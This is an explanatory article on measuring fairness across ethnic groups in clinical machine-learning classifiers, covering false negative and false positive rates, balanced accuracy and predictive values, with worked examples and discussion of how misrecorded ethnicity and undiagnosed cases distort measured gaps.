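# Measuring fairness across ethnic groups in clinical machine-learning classifiers: false negative rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy

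## What a clinical classifier gets wrong, and how its errors are counted by ethnic group

A clinical classifier is a model that turns a patient's data into a score and labels the patient positive when the score reaches a threshold. Some classifiers look for disease on a scan or photograph. Others estimate how likely a patient is to fall ill, or help a surgeon choose between operations. All of them sometimes label a patient who has the condition as negative (a false negative) or a patient who does not have it as positive (a false positive, or false alarm). Measuring fairness across ethnic groups means counting both kinds of error separately for each group and comparing the results, for example to see whether the classifier misses the condition more often in South Asian patients who have it than in White patients who have it.

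Most researchers do not test clinical models for racial bias, but those who do often find it. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of models that identify patients' conditions from electronic health records, in which only 5% of the studies had assessed fairness. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that had tested for racial bias, and 8 concluded that it was present.

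### From score to decision

The score is usually a probability. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. The surgeon then has to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one, and the threshold determines which scores lead to which choice. At a threshold of 10%, a commonly recommended value, every woman with an estimated probability of 10% or more becomes a candidate for advanced surgery.

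Researchers mark each of these calls right or wrong by comparing it with a label, the patient's recorded outcome or diagnosis. Labels can also be wrong, and can be wrong more often in one group than in another, but the error counts treat them as correct. Each comparison has four possible results. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts of these results for ADNEX in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

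| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Called negative | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Lowering the threshold would turn some of the 20 false negatives into true positives, but it would also produce more false positives among the women with benign tumours. Raising it would do the reverse. The effect can be large. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system alongside human readers in London without letting it affect care. At the first threshold they tried, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they chose a stricter threshold, and the system's recall rate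 there fell to 6.7%. The model was the same in both periods, but the women screened were different.

An error rate describes a classifier at a particular threshold. Anyone who compares error rates between ethnic groups needs to know which threshold was used and whether it was the same for every group.

### What each error costs a patient

In the ovarian case, a false negative means that a woman with cancer has the conservative operation when she needed the advanced one, and a false positive means that a woman with a benign tumour has more surgery than she needed. Van Calster and colleagues regard the first error as typically more severe, and the choice of threshold expresses how much more. A surgeon who chooses the advanced operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of a necessary operation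 as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians disagree about the right threshold. When the ADNEX researchers consulted doctors from different countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting up to 1.5.

The consequences of each kind of error are different in screening. England's diabetic eye screening programme photographs the retinas of people with diabetes, and human graders refer those with sight-threatening disease to hospital. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight commercial systems could do the first sort, using 201,438 screening visits in North East London. In the intended use, a positive call sends the photographs to a human grader and a negative call takes them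 out of the queue. A false negative therefore means that no grader sees the photographs of a patient who needs referral, and the disease progresses for the year or two until the next routine appointment. A false positive harms the patient much less, because a grader looks at the photographs and overrules the software, but it takes up the grader's time.

False positives can have more serious consequences outside the eye programme. A woman with a false-positive mammogram goes back for further tests. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* lists psychological distress, anxiety and lower attendance at later screening rounds among the possible consequences, even though these women have a raised long-term risk of breast cancer.

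The eye systems also show that the two errors can be most common in different groups. Among patients with disease that needed referral, a system called Retmarker missed 12.4% of White patients, 17.2% of South Asian patients and 19.7% of Black patients, excluding photographs that human graders could not grade. Its false alarms were most frequent among White patients. A second system, EyeArt, missed around 2% of patients with such disease in each group, but raised false alarms for 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients who did not need referral.

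Rudnicka and colleagues traced the variation in missed cases to the mildest grade of retinopathy that warrants referral. For the more dangerous grades, each system's detection rate typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between subgroups. The systems return a positive result for any sign of retinopathy, or for an image they cannot assess, so many of the false positives were patients with early disease that did not yet need hospital care.

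### The measures and their formulas

Let $TP_g$, $FN_g$, $FP_g$ and $TN_g$ stand for the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in an ethnic group $g$. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier calls negative, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom it calls positive:

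$$\mathrm{FNR}_g = \frac{FN_g}{TP_g + FN_g} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}$$

Medical papers more often report the complements. Sensitivity is 1 minus the FNR, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{BA}_g = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR}_g) + (1-\mathrm{FPR}_g)}{2} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FNR}_g + \mathrm{FPR}_g}{2}$$

For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the FNR is 20/434, or 0.05, the FPR is 164/460, or 0.36, and the balanced accuracy is 0.80. A classifier that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The formula weights the two error rates equally, regardless of how many patients each rate is based on or how much harm each error does. A surgeon who considers a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary operation would not weight them equally.

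The denominators matter. The FNR and the FPR each start from patients whose true condition researchers already know, and ask what the classifier called them. A doctor with a positive result in hand has the opposite problem, and for that the relevant figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients called positive who have the condition. For ADNEX it is 414/578, or 0.72. PPV depends on the error rates and also on prevalence, the share of the group that has the condition, written $\pi_g$:

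$$\mathrm{PPV}_g = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR}_g)\,\pi_g}{(1-\mathrm{FNR}_g)\,\pi_g + \mathrm{FPR}_g\,(1-\pi_g)}$$

A classifier can have the same FNR and FPR in two groups but a different positive predictive value (PPV) in each, because PPV also depends on how common the condition is. With an FNR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, the PPV is 0.47 in a group where 10% of people have the condition and 0.59 in a group where 15% do.

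Two further measures describe the scores before anyone applies a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for a model that is no better than chance, and 0.91 for ADNEX. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than its predicted risks added up to.

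A model can have a high AUROC and still miss many patients at the chosen threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the women would still be ranked in the same order. But every woman would then fall below the 10% threshold, so the FNR would be 1. Similarly, if a model ranks patients equally well within two ethnic groups but gives systematically lower scores in one of them, its AUROC will be the same in both groups but the number of patients it misses will differ.

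Net benefit brings in the relative harm of the two errors. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative harm, per patient. With $n_g$ patients in the group and a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NB}_g = \frac{TP_g}{n_g} - \frac{FP_g}{n_g}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, which corresponds to the surgeon's nine-to-one judgement. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery and 0 for giving it to none. At this threshold, using the model is therefore only slightly better than giving every woman advanced surgery.

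### A worked example with four groups

An invented data set of 10,000 patients, 1,060 of whom have a given condition, illustrates the calculations for each ethnic group. One classifier labels every patient positive or negative for the condition, using the same threshold for everyone.

| Group | Patients | With condition | Missed (false negatives) | False alarms (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
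| White | 8,000 | 800 | 160 | 720 |
| South Asian | 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 44 |
| Black | 800 | 120 | 12 | 136 |
| Mixed or other | 200 | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 1,060 | 213 | 918 |

The FNR for South Asian patients is 36/120, or 0.30. The FPR is 44/880, or 0.05, where 880 is the number of South Asian patients without the condition. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.825. The same steps give the other rows.

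| Group | FNR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Black | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.44 |
| Mixed or other | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.45 |
| All patients | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The pooled FNR in the bottom row is about 0.20, meaning that the classifier misses about one in five patients with the condition. The rate is the same for White patients, but the classifier misses three in ten South Asian patients with the condition and one in ten Black patients. A hospital that computed only the pooled rate would not see these differences, for two reasons. White patients make up 800 of the 1,060 people with the condition, so their rate dominates the average. The South Asian and Black groups each contain 120 people with the condition, and because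 the South Asian rate is 0.10 above the White rate and the Black rate is 0.10 below it, the two differences cancel exactly.

If the classifier missed South Asian patients at the same rate as White patients, it would miss 24 of them instead of 36. If it raised false alarms for Black patients at the same rate as for White patients, it would raise them for 68 Black patients instead of 136.

A gap is the difference in a measure between two named groups. For example, the FNR gap between South Asian and White patients is 0.10. With four groups, there are six gaps for every measure, so analysts often summarize them as a range, which is the largest group value minus the smallest.

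Balanced accuracy can hide differences between groups. In this table, the classifier scores 0.85 for both White and Black patients, but it misses White patients with the condition twice as often and raises false alarms for Black patients twice as often. These differences offset each other in the average. Whether the two groups are equally well off depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm do in the clinic concerned, which an average of the two rates doesn't measure.

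### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a classifier labels correctly, is more familiar than any of these measures, but also more misleading. In the invented data, it is highest among South Asian patients, at 0.92, even though the classifier misses a larger share of people with the condition in that group than in any other. Accuracy is high because most South Asian patients do not have the condition, and the 836 whom the classifier correctly labels negative far outnumber the 36 whose condition it misses.

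Something similar happened in *Social determinants of healthy aging* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to predict healthy ageing from social circumstances such as insurance, employment and housing. The data came from All of Us, an American research programme that combines volunteers' survey answers with their health records. The main analysis covered 99,936 people aged 50 or older, of whom 44,109 counted as ageing healthily. Ageing healthily meant reaching 75 with none of the chronic illnesses on a standard index, no diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and no record of assisted living. The study left out people under 75 who were free of those illnesses, since nobody could yet say how they would age.

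The positive label in this study is a good outcome, healthy ageing, which reverses the usual meaning of the errors. A false negative is a healthy older person whom the model classifies as unhealthy. Chen and colleagues warn that if a model recognises healthy ageing less accurately in disadvantaged groups, people in those groups may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment.

These are the reported figures for the study's best model. Negative predictive value is the share of people the model classified as negative who did not have the outcome.

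| Measure | Black participants | White participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

The model correctly identified 81% of the White participants who had aged healthily and 34% of the Black participants who had, giving FNRs of 0.19 and 0.66. Chen and colleagues had planned to compare sensitivity between groups and to accept any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as parity. The sensitivity ratio was 0.42, far outside that range. They nevertheless wrote that the ratios of accuracy and PPV "showed no evidence of model biases towards a specific population", and they based their case for the model's fairness on the two predictive values. They acknowledged as a limitation that their metrics might mask underlying disparities.

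Prevalence explains how the model could be more accurate for Black participants (77%) than for White participants (70%), even though it recognised Black participants so poorly. In the whole cohort, 25% of Black participants and 50% of White participants counted as ageing healthily. A model that called every Black participant negative would be right about 75% of the time, so the actual model was only slightly better. Giving every White participant the same label would be right half the time, so 70% is a real improvement.

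PPV failed to show the problem for a different reason. It is calculated only from the participants whom the model called positive. If the test data had the same prevalences as the cohort, the published figures imply that these were about 61% of White participants and only about 14% of Black ones. PPV therefore leaves out the much larger number of healthy Black participants whom the model did not call positive.

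The published table does not include the FPRs, but the same calculation gives roughly 0.08 for Black participants and 0.40 for White participants. Balanced accuracy is then about 0.63 and 0.70 respectively, which ranks the two groups in the opposite order from plain accuracy. The gap in balanced accuracy is only 0.07, although sensitivity differs by 0.47. As in the invented data, the group with more misses had fewer false alarms, so averaging sensitivity and specificity hid most of the difference.

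### Where equal error rates came from

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the best-known version of the proposal that a fair classifier should make errors at equal rates in every group. They wrote about credit, hiring, education and criminal justice, and their case study was the FICO score, which American lenders use to judge borrowers.

Hardt and colleagues objected to two existing approaches to fairness. Withholding race, sex and other protected attributes from a model does not work, because the model can reconstruct them from other features in the data. The second approach, demographic parity, requires the model to give positive decisions to the same share of every group. They argued that a lender could satisfy this requirement by choosing creditworthy applicants in one group and choosing carelessly in another, as long as the percentages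 matched, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true outcome. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's call and $A$ for the group, with 1 meaning positive. Equalized odds holds when

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=y)$$

is the same for every group $a$, both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$. The first condition makes sensitivity equal, and with it the FNR. The second makes the FPR equal. A perfect classifier always passes. A classifier that works well only for the majority does not, and Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since it gives whoever runs the model a reason to collect better data on everyone else. They also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable outcome. In lending,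 it says that applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

The classifier in the invented data fails both conditions. Equalized odds requires all four groups to have the same pair of rates, but each group has a different pair.

Fairness conditions based on error rates suit medicine better than demographic parity because they allow for differences in prevalence, and diseases are often more common in one group than in another. Gao and colleagues give the example of multiple sclerosis, which affects more women than men. A model forced to diagnose it equally often in both sexes would get some diagnoses wrong. Error rates also correspond to harms that clinicians recognise. Gao and colleagues describe chest X-ray models that under-diagnosed patients in under-served groups, including Hispanic women, who might then have waited longer for care.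 The FNR was the obvious rate to compare in that case. For a rapid COVID-19 screening tool in emergency departments, other researchers chose equalized odds, because a high FNR in one group would leave infected patients without proper monitoring and a high FPR would put others through needless tests.

Hardt and colleagues thought of the positive outcome as the desirable one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In a clinic, the positive outcome is usually a disease, and the patient benefits from a correct positive call by getting treatment. Equal opportunity then means that the classifier is equally likely to detect illness in sick patients from every group. When the positive label marks good health instead, as it did for healthy ageing, the formula is the same but a false negative causes a different harm.

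The early medical studies measured fairness in different ways. Huang and colleagues reviewed 12 of them, all published between 2019 and 2021. Five compared FNRs or sensitivities between groups, four used some form of accuracy, and nine used only one metric. Only one of the 12, a study of models that predict patients' future health care spending, used balanced accuracy.

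## Defining the ethnic groups and checking the recorded diagnoses

Every rate in the worked example depends on each patient's ethnic group and whether the patient has the condition, neither of which comes from the classifier. Both are recorded correctly in the invented data, but in real hospital data, staff leave ethnicity blank or enter it wrongly, and some patients with a disease have never been diagnosed. Either problem changes a group's FNR and FPR, even though the classifier's predictions stay the same.

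### Who records ethnicity, and in which categories

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) treats patients' own reports of their ethnicity as the gold standard. Health systems often have less reliable records, such as forms with a few fixed options or entries made by someone other than the patient. Some databases don't record ethnicity, including the joint replacement registry for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so researchers using that registry take it from linked hospital records (Ahmed, 2026, *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*). A large American database of hospital stays dropped its race field from the 2023 release. Across American health data, misclassification of race and ethnicity is most common among Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients.

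Self-reported answers still need a sorting rule because some people name more than one group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues put everyone who identified as Black in one group, then assigned the remaining patients who named another group, such as Hispanic, to that group, and counted the rest as White. Patients who were both Black and Hispanic were therefore counted as Black and could not be analysed separately.

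Researchers do not agree on the categories. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care AI, 47 of which compared racial or ethnic groups. They cite an earlier count that found 14 different sets of racial categories in 60 papers from a fairness conference. None of the 14 sets matched the US Census standards. Researchers often use whatever categories the data contain, or reduce them to two because their method needs a binary variable. According to other work that Mahamadou and colleagues cite, a small change of definition can double the measured disparity.

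Changing how the groups are defined can also hide a disparity. Suppose the hospital in the worked example compared White patients with everyone else. The merged group would have 260 patients with the condition. The classifier misses 53 of them, so the group's FNR would be 0.20, the same as for White patients. Its FPR would be 0.11, compared with 0.10 for White patients. The classifier would look almost perfectly fair because the differences for South Asian and Black patients offset each other, as they do in the pooled rates.

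Splitting groups finely can leave only a handful of patients in some groups, which makes the rates for those groups unreliable. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) evaluated a COVID-19 risk model on records with 8 different answers to the question on race and 48 to the question on ethnicity, but the sample was too small to divide each racial group into Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

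The categories used for evaluation do not have to be the ones used for training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), which is not about medicine, studied people whom American data often label "Asian Pacific Islander". The researchers trained models with these people in one group, in two groups, or in more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. For every model, they measured the largest difference in sensitivity across the finest groups, keeping only groups with at least 300 people and at least 30 positive and 30 negative labels. Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest difference. A developer who had to train on broad categories can still evaluate on narrow ones if those were recorded.

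### "Other" and "not recorded"

Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, built models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. They used an American surgical registry and sorted its 112,077 patients into White (67.2%), Black (9.2%), other (5.6%) and not recorded (18%). The group with no recorded race had about 20,000 patients, more than the Black and "other" groups combined.

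FNR and FPR differed significantly between the groups in all four models. "Other" patients consistently had the lowest FPR, and in three of the four models they had a higher FNR than Black patients. They were also the only group for which the models failed the four-fifths rule, a screening test that compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction.

This result is hard to act on because "Other" is not a community that a hospital could consult or recruit into its next data set. Ahmed reports that Lucas and colleagues thought the category might include patients whose race was misclassified or who had not identified it themselves. The failure could come from one ethnic group within the 5.6%, from several, or from poor record-keeping. If many of the 20,000 unrecorded patients were Black, the published rates for Black patients leave many of them out.

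Many researchers drop patients with missing ethnicity instead. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, excluded about 13,500 of 129,203 patients because their sex, race or ethnicity was missing. They chose not to guess the missing values because bad guesses would have affected their fairness results.

Dropping patients with no recorded ethnicity is safe only if the classifier does as well on them as on those who remain. Suppose that 30 of the 120 South Asian patients with the condition in the worked example had no recorded ethnicity, and that the classifier missed 15 of them, perhaps because people who rarely see a doctor have incomplete records in general. Dropping those 30 would leave 90 patients and 21 misses. The measured FNR would fall from 0.30 to 0.23, which would hide most of the gap with White patients.

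### How wrong ethnicity distorts a gap

Analysts can also infer missing ethnicity. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a patient's surname and the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups. Its AUROC is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, which is not much better than guessing.

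With these probabilities, an analyst can compute a weighted FNR. If $p_{ig}$ is the probability that patient $i$ belongs to group $g$, $Y_i$ is the patient's label and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the classifier's call, then

$$W_g = \frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,Y_i\,(1-\hat{Y}_i)}{\sum_i p_{ig}\,Y_i}$$

A missed patient with a 0.7 probability of being Hispanic counts as 0.7 of a missed Hispanic patient. Wastvedt and colleagues worked out how far this estimate is from the truth in a large sample:

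$$W_g - \mathrm{FNR}_g = \frac{(1-W_g)\,F\,\varepsilon - W_g\,(1-F)\,\varepsilon'}{s_g}$$

Here $F$ is the FNR across all patients, and $s_g$ is the group's share of all patients with the condition. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average amount by which the probabilities overstate membership of the group among patients the classifier missed, and $\varepsilon'$ is the same average among patients it found. The formula also covers ordinary recording errors if every probability is 1 or 0.

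For example, suppose that among patients with the condition, staff had recorded 40 South Asian patients as White and 40 White patients as South Asian. If these recording errors were independent of the classifier's errors, the 40 South Asian patients would include 12 misses and the 40 White patients 8. The recorded South Asian group would then have 36 − 12 + 8 = 32 misses among 120 patients, an FNR of 0.27 instead of 0.30. In the formula, $\varepsilon$ is −4/213 and $\varepsilon'$ is 4/847, which gives the same error of −0.03. The White FNR would rise to 0.205, and the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.06.

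Random mix-ups like this make groups look more alike than they are. Mix-ups related to the classifier's errors can reverse the apparent difference between groups. If 20 of the 40 misrecorded South Asian patients had been misses, the measured FNR would be 0.20 for South Asian patients and 0.215 for White patients, and the hospital would conclude that South Asian patients were slightly better off.

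Collecting more records reduces chance variation but not this bias. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest recalculating the rates under a range of assumed errors. They did so for a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. When they assumed that the ethnicity errors were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in FPR between groups persisted even at high levels of error. When they assumed that the two were perfectly correlated and that the estimated group sizes were off by 20%, which they considered an extreme case, the plausible ranges for all four groups overlapped. They had excluded two of the original six groups, Asian and multiracial women, because they could not find accurate osteoporosis rates for them.

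### When the label measures the wrong thing

Errors in the second column, the labels, can be harder to notice. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The extra help is for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost.

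Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and health records from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

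The averages for the whole sample suggest why cost was a poor substitute for need.

| Average | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Black patients also went to the emergency department more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending at a given level of illness to unequal access to care.

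Comparing error rates would not have exposed the problem if the evaluator had used cost as the label. A sick Black patient whose care cost little would count as a true negative and so be left out of the denominator of the FNR. The researchers needed a separate measure of health to identify such patients. Their count of illnesses also depended partly on doctors making diagnoses, but laboratory results were consistent with it. Mean HbA1c, a blood test result that reflects average blood sugar, was 6.4% in Black patients and 5.9% in White patients.

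### Cases that nobody diagnosed

Even a label for the right disease misses people who have it but were never diagnosed. If a group has 100 true cases and doctors diagnosed only 70 of them, the label misses the other 30.

| | Recorded cases | Unrecorded cases | All true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Called negative | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The classifier missed 10 of the 70 recorded cases, so an evaluator who trusts the records reports an FNR of 0.14. It also missed 25 of the 30 unrecorded cases, so the true FNR is 35/100, or 0.35. The evaluator counts those 25 misses as true negatives and the 5 unrecorded cases that the classifier found as false positives, which penalises the classifier for finding patients whom doctors had overlooked.

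The FPR hardly changes. If the group also contains 900 people without the condition, and the classifier wrongly flags 45 of them, the true FPR is 0.050 and the measured FPR is 50/930, or 0.054. The measured balanced accuracy is much too high, at 0.90 instead of 0.80.

In a second group, doctors diagnosed all 100 cases and the classifier missed 20, so the measured and true FNR are both 0.20. The classifier misses far more of the first group's cases, even though that group's measured FNR is lower, at 0.14.

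If $d$ is the share of true cases that doctors recorded, the true FNR is

$$\mathrm{FNR} = d \times \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{recorded}} + (1-d)\times \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{unrecorded}}$$

The measured false negative rate is correct only if the classifier misses recorded and unrecorded cases equally often. A classifier trained on the same records is likely to miss unrecorded cases more often, because its training data label undiagnosed patients as healthy.

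*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested the effect of such training on medical image classifiers by relabelling a random 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative, training models on the altered data, and testing them on correct labels. The models were no less accurate when the groups' images were hard to tell apart (AUROC below 0.9 for identifying the group), because they could apply what they had learned from the correctly labelled group. As the groups became easier to distinguish, accuracy fell more for the under-diagnosed group. Ethnic groups can be very easy to distinguish. In work Ahmed cites, models identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, though only 0.81 from mammograms.

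### Gaps in the records and the choice of case definition

The evaluator's records may also lack a diagnosis that the patient received elsewhere. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, studied this problem with models that predict type 2 diabetes. They linked health records, mostly from Florida, to claims from Medicare and from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The claims show visits to any provider, so the researchers could calculate the share of each patient's visits that also appeared in the health records. They called a patient's records high-continuity if this share was at least 20%.

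Only about a quarter of the diabetes patients reached even that level. Under the broadest definition of diabetes, the proportion was 19.5% for White patients, 34.5% for Black patients and 39.1% for Hispanic patients. The researchers suggest that the linked Medicaid claims may explain why minority patients had more complete records, the reverse of what might be expected.

Models trained on high-continuity records did badly on low-continuity records. Under the broadest definition, the AUROC fell from 0.90 on other high-continuity records to 0.57 on low-continuity ones. The FPR rose from 0.03 to 0.25 for White patients and from 0.08 to 0.49 for Black patients, so the gap between the groups widened from about 0.05 to 0.24.

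The definition of a case also mattered. The researchers tried three: a diabetes code at two outpatient visits within 18 months or at one hospital stay, a code followed by a diabetes prescription within 90 days, and a code followed by an HbA1c result of at least 6.5% within 90 days. At least one definition was met by 34,130 patients, but only 802 met all three. These are the FPRs of the models the researchers trained and tested on all records.

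| Definition of a case | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated code or hospital stay | 0.073 | 0.186 | 0.172 | 0.293 |
| Code and prescription | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| Code and blood test | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.144 |

False positives were more than twice as common among Black patients as among White patients under the repeated-code definition, but more common among White patients under the other two definitions. Huang, Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models had consistently larger false positive errors for Black and Hispanic patients. The change of label may explain the reversal, but so may the model and the matched set of patients without diabetes, which also differed for each definition.

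They named the FNR as their main concern because it covers people whose diabetes could have been prevented, but their tables give only the FPR. It is therefore unknown how the definitions affected missed cases by race. The paper is also an unfinished preprint, with placeholders where the study dates should be, so its exact figures need some caution.

### Treating unrecorded cases as unknown

Tran and colleagues assumed that many cases of Alzheimer's disease were missing from the records. Of 97,403 patients aged 65 to 90 at the University of California, Los Angeles, 4,250 had a recorded diagnosis. They compared the recorded prevalence in each ethnic group with estimates from long-term cohort studies.

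| Group | Recorded diagnosis | Expected from cohort studies | Diagnosis or proxy sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10.0% | 18.7% |
| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.3% | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.4% |

If those estimates hold for this hospital, the records contain about 43% of the expected cases among White patients and 31% among African American and Hispanic patients.

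The usual approach labels everyone without a diagnosis as negative. Tran and colleagues used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats these patients' disease status as unknown. They first labelled patients as negative if they looked less like an Alzheimer's case than any diagnosed patient did. They then labelled some of the patients who most resembled diagnosed ones as positive, until the share of positives in each group matched the cohort estimate. After training a classifier on these labels, they chose a separate threshold for each group.

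The new classifier had an FNR between 0.19 and 0.23 in the four groups, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for a conventional classifier trained on the same kinds of information. The new classifier's FPR was higher, at 0.04 compared with 0.01 to 0.03.

These rates depend on how the researchers decided who had undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease. They had no examination results, so they used related diagnosis codes and medications as proxies. The proxies suggest far more disease than the cohort studies do, and more than twice as much among East Asian patients (last column of the table). Some patients with these proxies probably have memory problems with another cause.

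The test is also partly circular, because memory loss was the classifier's second most important input and a code for it was the only proxy sign for 44.6% of the undiagnosed cases. When the researchers removed that code from the proxies, sensitivity fell from about 0.8 to between 0.59 and 0.68. The comparison is good evidence that treating undiagnosed patients as healthy does harm, but the FNRs are provisional until the researchers complete their planned review of the patients' charts.

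### Checks an evaluator can make

The easiest check is to compare recorded prevalence with an outside estimate for each group, as in the Alzheimer's study. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* cautions that unequal detection of diabetes could exaggerate or hide differences between racial groups, but considers this less of a concern because national figures on diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes showed no clear difference in detection. Where claims data exist, an evaluator can also repeat the analysis on patients with fuller records. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* examined 42 clinical variables and found fewer errors in patients whose records captured more of their care. Capturing about 30% of care was a workable cut-off.

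An evaluator can also calculate how many undiagnosed cases would change the conclusion. In the worked example, the FNR is 0.10 for Black patients and 0.20 for White patients. If the classifier called $x$ undiagnosed Black patients negative, the true FNR for Black patients would be $(12+x)/(120+x)$, which reaches 0.20 when $x$ is 15. The classifier called 544 Black patients with no recorded condition negative, so the difference between the groups would disappear if 15 of them, just under 3%, had the condition.

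Chart review can show whether that is plausible. Clinicians read the full notes of a random sample of patients and decide who had the condition. The sample has to include patients whom the classifier classified as negative. In the example with 30 unrecorded cases, reviewing only the patients classified as positive would find the 5 cases that the classifier detected and none of the 25 that it missed.

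Reviewing one discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians, according to Gao and Gronsbell (2025) in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, so 1,000 summaries could take one reader more than 160 hours. They propose a method that gives more precise results from a small sample of reviewed charts. Within each ethnic group, the evaluator uses the reviewed charts to fit a regression that estimates how likely a patient is to have the condition, given the classifier's score and other clinical information. The evaluator then applies the regression to all the unreviewed patients and computes the group's error rates from the estimates. In two audits with real data, this cut the variance of the results by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of reviewed charts would. The method works only if the evaluator picks the charts at random,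 so a sample of patients whom doctors chose to test is not suitable.

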